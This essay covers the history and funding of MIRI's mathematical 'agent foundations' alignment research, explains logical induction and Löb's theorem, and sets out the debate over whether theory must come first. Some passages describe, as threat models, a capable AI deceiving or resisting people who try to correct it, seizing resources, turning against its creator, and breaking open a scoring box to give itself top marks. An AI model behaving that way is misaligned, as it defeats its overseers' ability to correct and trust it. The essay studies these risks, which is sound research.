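# Why donors funded mathematical AI alignment theory at MIRI, and how that research came to be dropped

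## MIRI, its research programmes and its funders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence smarter than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2013 it took its present name and made mathematics its main work. Its researchers wrote definitions, proved theorems and posed open problems about how an ideal agent would reason and choose. They asked donors to fund this research, called agent foundations, because they believed safe advanced AI needed such a theory first. It was MIRI's primary focus only until about 2017 and continued there on a smaller scale until June 2024, when the team left to pursue it independently. MIRI now works mainly to persuade governments and the public that the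 race to build superintelligent AI has to stop.

Behind the mathematics lay the problem of alignment: making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out why MIRI expected trouble by default. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, they argued, so a very capable machine with almost any goal would have reason to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it. No malice comes into it. Their own definition of "aligned" was a little stricter than the usual one: a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. (A machine that faithfully carried out a tyrant's wishes would do what its user intends and still fail that test.)

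### What agent foundations is

The 2014 paper, MIRI's first research agenda, named three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers fix their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein thought reliability offered the most questions on which anyone could make progress at the time, so "highly reliable agent designs" took up the largest part of the agenda.

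Four topics came under that heading. Work on realistic world-models concerns how an agent can learn about a world it is part of. Decision theory covers what it would mean for an idealised decision-maker to choose well. Logical uncertainty is about how confident to be in a mathematical statement that would take too long to check, and Vingean reflection is about how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself, such as its own successors.

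One of the open problems gives a fair idea of the work. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an idealised predictor that receives one bit (a 0 or a 1) from its environment at each turn and predicts the bits that follow. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. Simpler programs start with more weight. In the usual formulation, a program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs whose output disagrees with the observed bits are eliminated. No real computer could run this predictor, but it has been very fruitful as a definition of ideal prediction.

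Solomonoff's predictor sits outside the world and receives observations of it through a single channel. A real AI system is a physical object inside the world it has to predict, so only environments that contain the system can be candidates. Soares and Fallenstein listed as an open technical problem, called "naturalized induction", the questions of which environments those are, what makes one simpler than another, and how to score the predictor. A solution would be a definition with theorems about it, and finding one would not require training or testing an AI system.

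The term "agent foundations" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means work on MIRI's agenda, which has the older label "highly reliable agent design", and on its close successor, a set of problems about "embedded agency", meaning agents that are smaller than their world and made of its parts. In the broad sense, it covers any attempt at a basic theory of agency, at MIRI or elsewhere. The ambiguity caused confusion in December 2020, when Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that a project had "largely failed". At least one reader described this as MIRI giving up on its approach to agent foundations. MIRI staff explained that the failed project was a different one, begun in 2017, and that work on the older agenda was continuing.

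### MIRI's phases

MIRI has changed its main activity more often than its reputation for mathematics would suggest. By its own account the phases ran like this:

| Period | Main focus |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Bringing about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem, at first under the name "Friendly AI" |
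| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities and fields of inquiry around existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its future) and better reasoning |
| 2013 to about 2017 | Agent foundations, and helping the young alignment field outside MIRI to a good start |
| 2017 to 2020 | A new, engineering-heavy set of alignment research directions |
| 2021 to 2022 | Regrouping: a search for better plans, with smaller-scale support for the existing research |
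| 2023 onwards | Policy and communications first, research second |

In the appeal for its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research into building such AI without catastrophe. This simplification is understandable in a sentence addressed to new donors, but it groups together years of trying to speed AI up, years of community building and years of mathematics.

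The longer version also has better outside support. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became MIRI's largest institutional funder, published an explanation of its first grant in 2016. Its staff understood the old Singularity Institute to have worked for several years mainly on communicating AI risk, by writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. The tax filings are consistent with this. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects the filings by year, shows income from programme services, where conference fees would normally appear, falling from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013.

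The 2017 change in MIRI's research was less sharp than a table can show. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described agent foundations as still "a major focus" alongside a new programme of building software with which researchers could test their intuitions. The new programme's most ambitious strand sought a replacement for gradient descent, which trains most modern AI through many small corrections, in the hope of building systems that people could understand from the start. The programme could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI kept the new programme's technical details private.

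Both programmes aimed at what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means making a vague concept clear enough to reason about without, in Soares's words, "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The post's example is infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is reasoning with a confused concept, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. A student today can think coherently about infinity by using concepts that later mathematicians worked out, without being any cleverer than those of 1700.

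Little of this shows in MIRI's current work. It still supports a small amount of in-house alignment research, but its two main teams work on communications and governance. In autumn 2026, MIRI's updates page featured a memo on China's statements about AI governance, a news and analysis channel, and an offer of 1,000 free copies of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence.

### Funders and spending

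MIRI's money has come from four kinds of funder. The first is a large foundation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which investigates causes and publishes its reasons. Its grants total $15.9 million in MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026. The second is smaller grantmakers with a special interest in catastrophic risk, including the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants paid largely by the Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn. The third is wealthy individuals who give directly, many of whom made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, such as Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, who has given $5.4 million. The rest comes from smaller donors, many of whom know MIRI through the online communities it helped to build. MIRI counts 4,872 contributors over its history.

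The list covers only donors who wish to appear on it, so it hides an important one. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* ranks an anonymous cryptocurrency investor as its largest contributor, above Open Philanthropy.

MIRI was a small organisation in its mathematical years. In 2013, the year it turned to agent foundations, it spent $702,093, little more than half of what it had spent the year before. By 2015 its annual spending had risen to $1.65 million. Soares told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that $3 million to $4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and operations staff, and that if MIRI also had two years of reserves, it would not need to spend more time on fundraising. Spending soon rose well above that level. MIRI (2024) put its yearly expenses for 2019 to 2023 at between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020). It expected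 to spend about $7.1 million in 2025.

### General support and the attribution problem

Because of the form these gifts took, their total is a very poor measure of what mathematical alignment theory cost.

Most of the money was unrestricted general support, which MIRI could spend on whatever work it chose. Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million in general support in 2017, expecting most of it to go on salaries for researchers, engineers and support staff. When it gave a further $7.7 million in 2020, it described the purpose only as "ongoing research and activities" related to reducing risks from advanced AI. General support can pay for mathematical research, software experiments or press work. This flexibility helps an organisation whose plans change, but the size of a grant doesn't show which work the funder wanted to support.

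Timing makes the problem much worse. Adding up the tax filings that ProPublica gathers, and grouping the years by MIRI's main focus, gives these totals:

| Years | MIRI's main focus | Contributions received | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations | $6.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2017–2020 | Engineering-heavy research | $23.5 million | $19.5 million |
| 2021–2022 | Regrouping | $27.4 million | $12.1 million |
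| 2023–2024 | Policy and communications | $1.8 million | $13.4 million |

Donors gave roughly $59 million over these twelve years, but only about 11 per cent of it while agent foundations was clearly the main programme. Including 2017, the year of the changeover, raises that share to about 21 per cent.

MIRI's largest gifts came late. Open Philanthropy made a $7.7 million grant in April 2020. MIRI (2020) expected this and the remainder of an earlier grant to cover about 60 per cent of its budget for two years. In May 2021, five months after Soares had written that the 2017 programme had largely failed and that MIRI was regrouping, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced $15.6 million from the anonymous investor and $4.4 million from Buterin. MIRI ranked these among the largest contributions to its "research program", but by then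 that phrase no longer referred to any one line of research. Large gifts have continued since MIRI turned to policy, but they should not be counted as funding for mathematics. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor among the new gifts.

Some of MIRI's spending after 2016 also went to agent foundations, whose researchers stayed on the payroll and kept producing work. The two pieces of work that MIRI picked out as its most interesting public research of 2020 were both theoretical: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of the boundary between an agent and its environment, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. The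 amount spent on this research is hard to estimate because ProPublica's figures sort spending by type, such as salaries, and not by research programme. A count of publications would also be a poor guide to where the effort went, because MIRI kept so much of its research private in those years.

Even the $5.1 million that MIRI spent from 2013 to 2016 is only a rough measure of what the mathematics cost. It includes office running costs, and from May 2016 some of the research staff were pursuing a second agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning. Still, it is probably the best single indication of scale. The programme cost a few million dollars in its central years, and the tens of millions came afterwards.

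MIRI also spent donations on plans it adopted after receiving them. From 2022 to 2024 it received about $3.4 million in contributions and spent about $18.7 million, so it paid for its turn to policy largely out of savings from earlier gifts. In 2024 MIRI acknowledged that it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also want to support policy and communications.

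The anonymous gift of 2021 came with a condition on when MIRI could spend it. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. By then the agent foundations team had been gone for at least six months, and MIRI's main project was a book for the general public.

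## What the money bought: logical induction as an example

The best-known result of the agent foundations programme is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines what it means to do this well and proves that a computer program can meet the definition. The paper is more than 120 pages long, and MIRI thought the result more impressive than its older work. Open Philanthropy examined the result in 2016, before MIRI had written it up, along with four others. Its reviewers found the five results as a whole technically nontrivial but unimpressive.

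### Uncertainty about mathematics

Mathematicians often have good grounds for believing a conjecture before anyone has proved it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that sort of belief to be expressed as a probability, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from basic arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone who obeyed the law would then have to be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. In effect, the theory describes reasoners who have already worked out every consequence of what they know.

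Real reasoners need time to think, and their probabilities ought to change as they do. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this in seminar slides. The probability of rolling a 7 on a ten-sided die is 10 per cent, however long you think about it. The probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 might reasonably be 10 per cent after a minute and 1 per cent after a day, and it should end at zero, because you can work out by thought alone that the digit is not a 7.

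It was unclear what would count as a solution. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 desirable properties, most of them from earlier literature, but some are incompatible. For example, no computable method can both arrive at consistent beliefs in the limit and become certain of every general law once it has seen all the instances. They designed their method to have just two of the properties: a computer should be able to run it, and no efficient opponent should be able to make unlimited money by betting against it. Ten more properties then followed as theorems. These theorems are the main evidence that the definition is a good one, and they are fairly strong evidence because the researchers did not have to build those ten properties into the method.

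### The market, the traders and the criterion

The definition treats probabilities as prices. A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of some formal language a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents on day *n* represents a probability of 75 per cent that day.

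A *deductive process* runs alongside the market, supplying theorems slowly but reliably. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

A *trader* is a strategy for betting against the market. For each day, it specifies which sentences to buy or sell shares in, and how many, given the prices through that day. The amounts must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader is *efficiently computable* if some program can write out its strategy for day *n* in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

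Most of a trader's shares may be in sentences that the deductive process hasn't reached, so the definition uses their value in every "plausible world". A plausible world on day *n* assigns true or false to each sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with Dₙ. Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value, in world W, of all the cash and shares the trader has accumulated by day *n*. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of these values, over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible gains grow without limit.

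A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process reaches the sentence, the trader risks another 50 cents each day. After that, every share it holds is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, and it gains 50 cents a day without limit, so the market fails the criterion. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. If the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B separately, a trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5 on shares that are together worth at least $10 in every world that remains plausible.

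Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their program goes through all the efficient traders, caps what each can lose, and combines them into one trader, giving later ones less and less weight. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the combined trader could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, so that trader's total gains never exceed $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none can.

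The search succeeds because each trader's orders change continuously with the price. One example is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". It is true if the price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. No price would be stable if traders could switch abruptly, but a trader that buys at one price and sells at another, and whose orders change continuously, must do nothing at some price in between. On a series of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents.

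### An example: distant digits of π

Suppose the *n*th sentence is "the digit of π at position Ack(*n*, *n*) is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that by *n* = 4 nobody could write the position out in full. The sentences are short and easy to produce. The deductive process will eventually settle whether each one is true, but only long after day *n*. What should the price of the *n*th sentence be on day *n*?

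Suppose the market keeps returning to a price of 8 cents. A trader could buy whenever that happens, holding no more than one unsettled share at a time to limit its risk. If one in ten of its shares turns out to be worth $1, it collects 10 cents on average for every 8 cents it spends. It can keep making this average profit of 2 cents a share forever, so it exploits the market. A trader that sold could exploit a market that kept returning to 12 cents in the same way. Any fixed gap above or below 10 cents gives some trader this opportunity, so a logical inductor's price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* has to approach 1/10 as *n* grows.

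The theorem assumes that the digits look random, in the sense that for any efficient method of picking out infinitely many of the sentences, even one that uses the market's own prices, the share of true sentences among those picked tends to 1/10. It doesn't prove that the digits of π meet this condition. If an efficient method could predict the digits, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect its predictions.

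A logical inductor's prices come to reflect a pattern before the claims that follow it are proved. For example, a very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. Running it on input *n* would prove the claim for that input, but might take longer than the age of the universe. Even so, the inductor's price on day *n* for the claim about input *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

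### Convergence, calibration and self-trust

Most of the other theorems are proved in the same way, by showing that if the property failed, some efficient trader could get rich. The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could buy at the low points and sell at the high points forever. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0. A sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between the two.

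Logical inductors are also calibrated, in that about 80 per cent of the sentences priced at about 80 cents are true, provided that this proportion converges. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where it may not. Sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in a block depends on the same unpredictable digit of π. The right price is 50 cents each time, yet after a block of a billion true sentences the past prices look far too low.

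The property closest to MIRI's concerns about safety is self-trust. Roughly, if P is the inductor's probability now and P′ its probability at some later date, then

P(A, given that P′(A) is above *p*) is at least about *p*.

On the assumption that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95 per cent, a logical inductor assigns the statement at least about 95 per cent now, even if its current probability without that assumption is low. The precise theorem allows for paradoxes, such as a sentence about the probability it will itself later be assigned, where deferring to the later probability would be a mistake.

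### What the theorems don't guarantee

MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the blog post that announced the result, described the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)". This understates the inefficiency, because the algorithm searches by brute force through all possible traders and price lists. It also cannot focus on one question, so nobody could direct it at a particular conjecture.

The more serious limitation is that the guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if you set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. Meeting the criterion therefore implies nothing about how good the prices are on any of the finitely many days a real machine will run.

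It is also impossible to compute, for every provable sentence and margin of error, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of $1. A program that did this could be used to decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that. This limit applies to every logical inductor, so better engineering will not remove it.

### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

Self-trust matters to MIRI because a capable AI system might rewrite itself or build another system to carry on its work. A second theme of agent foundations is how an agent could have good reason to trust such a successor.

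Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it has to rely on a general argument that the successor will act only when it has proved the action safe, and that whatever the axioms prove is true.

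Unfortunately, the agent cannot prove that last claim. Write □A for "the axioms prove A". By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, any system capable of ordinary arithmetic obeys

□(□A → A) → □A.

If the system proves "if A is provable, then A is true", then it also proves A. An agent that could prove the first statement for every A could therefore prove everything, including that 0 = 1 and that every dangerous action is safe. A consistent agent can prove that a proof's conclusion is trustworthy only when its axioms already prove that conclusion, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor. It could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

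Löb's theorem also causes trouble in much simpler decisions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it proves that choice better, and otherwise takes the $10. Let A be the statement "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing". If the program found a proof of A, it would take the $5. The first half of A would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if A is provable, A is true, and the program can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem A is then provable, and a program that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

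Attempts to get round the obstacle have continued for more than a decade. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows how each agent can approve the next within one unusual formal system, and concludes that a more standard solution is unlikely. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two replacements that avoid the problem. Logical induction suggests another route, because its self-trust rests on probability rather than proof. But the theorem covers only an algorithm's trust in its own later probabilities, not trust in a different and more capable machine. When Abram Demski left MIRI in 2024, his main research programme was still the wider question of when one intelligence can trust another, as he wrote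 in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*.

### The four problems of embedded agency

By 2018 MIRI's researchers had regrouped these questions under the heading of embedded agency. Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four overlapping areas:

- Decision theory asks what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself one more fact about the world, as in the $5 and $10 problem.
- Embedded world-models are models of the world that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world, and logical uncertainty belongs here.
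- Robust delegation is the problem of creating a more intelligent successor that will respect its creator's goals and not use its intelligence against the creator.
- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts, including any goal-seeking processes that arise in it by accident, from working against the whole.

Logical induction is a partial answer to one question in one of these areas.

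### From a theorem to a safer system

Garrabrant and colleagues never meant anyone to run their algorithm. They hoped that engineers would find it easier to build reliable systems if they could relate their approximations to an ideal method that is known to behave well. For that to make a real AI system safer, several things have to be true:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A computable method meets the logical induction criterion | Proved |
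| Any method that meets it has calibration, self-trust and the other properties in the long run | Proved |
| The criterion captures an important part of good reasoning | Argued, with the theorems as evidence |
| A practical program can come close enough to the ideal to share its good behaviour within a useful time | Hoped for |
| The theory extends from beliefs to decisions, and to trust in more capable successors | Hoped for, with partial results |
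| Developers build advanced AI in a way that lets them apply the theory | Hoped for |
| More reliable reasoning leads to safer behaviour | Hoped for |

Solomonoff's ideal predictor is a precedent for the practical step. It is not even computable, yet its basic idea of consulting many hypotheses, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning. This is encouraging about the usefulness of logical induction, but less so about safety, where the point of a theorem is the guarantee it provides. A practical method based on logical induction would not automatically come with a guarantee, and the results about day 23 and the missing timetable show that it would need new theorems about finite stretches of time.

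Extending the theory to decisions is also difficult. To choose between actions, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take. For a deterministic program, that means reasoning sensibly about something logically impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical inductors would do this well, but they had not proved it and listed it as an open question.

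The last step depends on matters outside the theorem. A logical inductor has beliefs but no goals, and accurate beliefs would help a system with harmful goals as much as one with good goals. MIRI treated choosing goals and correcting mistakes as separate problems in its agenda, and a safe system would need solutions to those too.

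## The argument that formal understanding must come first

Most of the steps from logical induction to a safer AI system were hopes, but MIRI had a general argument for paying for such work anyway. It never set the argument out in one place, but four of its texts together supply these premises:

1. The first failure of a very capable AI system may be impossible to undo, so its makers can't rely on trial and error.
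2. Nobody can yet say what a safe agent would be, even with unlimited computing power.
3. Mathematics about idealised cases is the way to find out.
4. The results will apply to the systems that people eventually build.
5. The results will arrive before those systems do.
6. A small group outside academia can find them.

The first four premises come mostly from the 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein and from Soares's *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a blog post that defended the choice of problems. Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue, contains the fullest defence of idealised cases. Soares's 2018 update is the main source for the claims about timing and small groups. The conclusion needs all six premises, so a donor who thought each one 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, would think the whole set only about 26 per cent likely.

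### The limits of trial and error

Both of the earlier texts use an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. Instead of using capacitors, as a human designer would have, one solution turned the tracks of the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had tested their designs only on a simulated board, with just the features they thought relevant, they would never have noticed this possibility. Soares and Fallenstein expected a machine smarter than its makers to find much stranger solutions, some of them catastrophic. They concluded that even extensive testing would not be enough without a formal understanding of why the system should behave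 well.

The example also shows that testing can reveal unexpected behavior. Bird and Layzell discovered the radio by running a physical circuit, and the surprise did no harm. MIRI's argument also depends on the claim that the first serious surprise from a very capable system might do harm.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, wrote the most careful outside assessment of the argument, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He accepted that some advanced systems would reach a point after which nobody could intervene. But he argued that if a lack of basic understanding exposes AI to many unforeseen problems, some of those problems should appear first in weaker systems, and researchers watching for them could then work out what theory they were missing. He made an exception for failures that arise only in systems with very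 powerful general abilities, and he was fairly sure that some failures would be of this kind.

In a comment on the assessment, Soares said he didn't expect most serious design flaws to cause a catastrophe. He thought the most likely result was a system that didn't work. Another likely result was a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time. He compared the mistakes he feared to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That choice looked small but was still causing security holes decades later.

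This is a more believable worry than instant disaster, but it is a weaker reason to put theory before experiment, because a team that can see its system is misaligned has learned something from trial and error, even if late. Yudkowsky had expected AI to go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for a much more gradual rise. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, judged that events had vindicated Christiano. A gradual rise gives researchers more weak systems to learn from, but it doesn't guarantee that the last and most dangerous failures will resemble the earlier ones, so the premise still holds if it is worded cautiously, with "may".

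### A problem that unlimited computing power would not solve

Soares asked readers to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and some robotic factories, and the simple goal of making the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define (carbon atoms, each bonded to four others) and the computer is fast enough to try almost anything, but nobody knows what program to write.

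Exhaustive search can solve some problems in principle. Suppose a box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program can search through hypotheses about the box in the way Solomonoff's predictor does, and give the answers that the surviving ones predict will score highest. It never has to know how a hypothesis works, because all it needs from each one is a predicted score. (The box has to be indestructible. Otherwise the best plan is probably to open it and make it give top marks every time.)

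The real world provides no score for how much diamond it contains, so the program would have to look inside its own model of the world, find the carbon atoms and count them. It would have to keep finding them after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and after discovering quantum mechanics. An exhaustive search through opaque hypotheses can't do this. Soares thought most of the AI field worked on problems people already knew how to solve in principle, and that MIRI should look for the ones they couldn't solve even with a Jupiter-sized computer. Its researchers looked for these problems by asking what they would still be unable to do if the challenge were far simpler.

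Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, but he doubted that anyone needed a better one. Engineers might instead train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, without writing down what good reasoning is. He took the idea largely from Christiano, who had written papers on agent foundations before developing it. Christiano argued that the system's model of what people want need only be roughly right at first. Even a crude model would predict that people don't want the system to kill them and would rather it asked before doing anything drastic, and the system could improve the model as it asked.

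MIRI had two replies to this. The agenda points out that understanding what someone intended is different from wanting it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Soares added that a supervisor's approval would not always be enough to guide a system much more intelligent than the supervisor. Both replies identify real gaps in Christiano's plan, but pursuing it may still be better than waiting for a definition that nobody has found.

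### Idealised cases and deconfusion

*The Rocket Alignment Problem* is set in a world with aircraft but no Newtonian physics or calculus. Alfonso thinks people can reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering on the way. Beth, whose institute shares MIRI's initials, answers that steering fins may stop working at great height, and that nobody can describe a path to the Moon even for a simplified craft. Her institute studies how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly spherical, airless Earth forever. She knows that no cannon will send anyone to the Moon, but she argues that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

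Beth also uses mathematics because it exposes mistakes. Someone with a huge flowchart of rudders and gears can meet every criticism by saying that their rocket won't do that. If the design and the scenario are precise, a critic can show that the design fails and the designer can try to repair it. This is a good answer to the common complaint that MIRI wanted mathematical certainty about a messy world. Beth expects a theorem about a vacuum to raise the chance of success from roughly zero to something higher, though pilots will still have to steer.

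Soares called the product of such work deconfusion. A few years before logical induction, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims. Logical induction was such a theory, and by the standard of deconfusion that mattered more than any one of its theorems. Soares still couldn't say exactly what it means for a system to reason about the real world, which is when some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin. By contrast, a program that plays Go is in no danger of taking over the world, partly because it reasons only about a Go board. Reasoning about the real world doesn't require accurate beliefs, since hunter-gatherers who believed that spirits filled the forest were still doing it.

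Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said in the same update that without this idea, MIRI's efforts would seem "mostly inane" to her. But deconfusion is hard for outsiders to verify. Soares acknowledged that the evidence for it was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

Ngo's 2018 essay *Realism about rationality* named the assumption behind the programme. Some concepts, such as momentum, have short, exact definitions and support precise predictions. Others, such as the fitness of an organism, are very useful but depend on so many circumstances that no comparably simple theory covers them. If intelligence is like momentum, a few people working with pencil and paper might find its laws. Ngo suspected that it was more like fitness, in which case a neat theory of ideal agents might be of little use for understanding real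 ones. Issa Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020) looked to this debate for the root of the disagreement over MIRI's research ("HRAD" stands for highly reliable agent design).

Ngo has since moved towards MIRI's side. He says in *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026) that he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, and he now works on it. When a reader of that essay objected that intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those of physics, the reply was that motion must have looked just as hopeless before Newton, and life before Darwin. A subject that nobody understands looks messy whether or not a simple theory of it exists.

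That answers anyone who is sure that no such theory exists, but it gives much less support to a research programme, because the examples all come from subjects where somebody did find one. The same reply conceded that not every field has turned out this way. Yudkowsky was also careful on this point, having Beth say that solving the cannonball problem might reveal something fundamental, "Or maybe not!"

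### Whether the results would carry over

MIRI hoped its theory would be general enough to help with any kind of advanced AI. Soares compared it to probability theory, which engineers use to understand many different programs, state their assumptions and work out when a method will fail, even though nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner.

Dewey looked for cases in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone find, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system, and found none. The obvious candidate was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts as well as predicts. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. He also thought that an ideal theory and a real system might have too little in common for the theory to help. Describing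 a neural network as a rough approximation to Solomonoff's predictor may be possible without helping an engineer predict how the network will fail.

Soares replied that AIXI had made little difference because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He thought the better precedents were Claude Shannon's work on chess, Alan Turing's on computation and the use of Bayesian probability in machine learning.

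Dewey put rough numbers on his doubts:

| Judgement | Dewey's probability |
|---|---|
| The theory would be applicable to advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| If it became mature, it would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming relatively little other alignment research | about 20% |
| Other research, especially training AI to reason as people do, was more promising | about 75% |
| If it became mature, it would significantly help, given the other research likely to happen | about 10% |

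He marked the 25 and 75 per cent figures with question marks, and the numbers don't multiply neatly. He treated the last figure, 10 per cent, as the one that mattered for decisions. But it is the chance that the theory would help *if it reached a high level of maturity*, so it leaves out the risk that MIRI would never get that far. He presumably thought the chance that the research would make advanced AI safer was lower than 10 per cent.

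Dewey wasn't sure that MIRI was much more hopeful than he was about applying the theory. They may have disagreed more about the alternatives. As he understood it, MIRI thought other research was very unlikely to make up for a lack of progress in MIRI's own work. Someone who held that view could reasonably back the theory even if it had a poor chance of success, because the alternatives would look worse.

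Christiano objected more specifically, arguing in 2016 that developers might reach human-level AI with known machine-learning methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AI and thought researchers should try to align it. A year later, in the discussion of Dewey's assessment, he added that ideal methods such as Solomonoff's predictor and logical induction have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. Since MIRI would have to solve these problems anyway, he thought it made sense to start with them and leave decision theory and logical uncertainty for later. Another participant concluded instead that a flawed ideal is a reason to look for a better one, which is consistent with MIRI's aims but further delays work on real systems.

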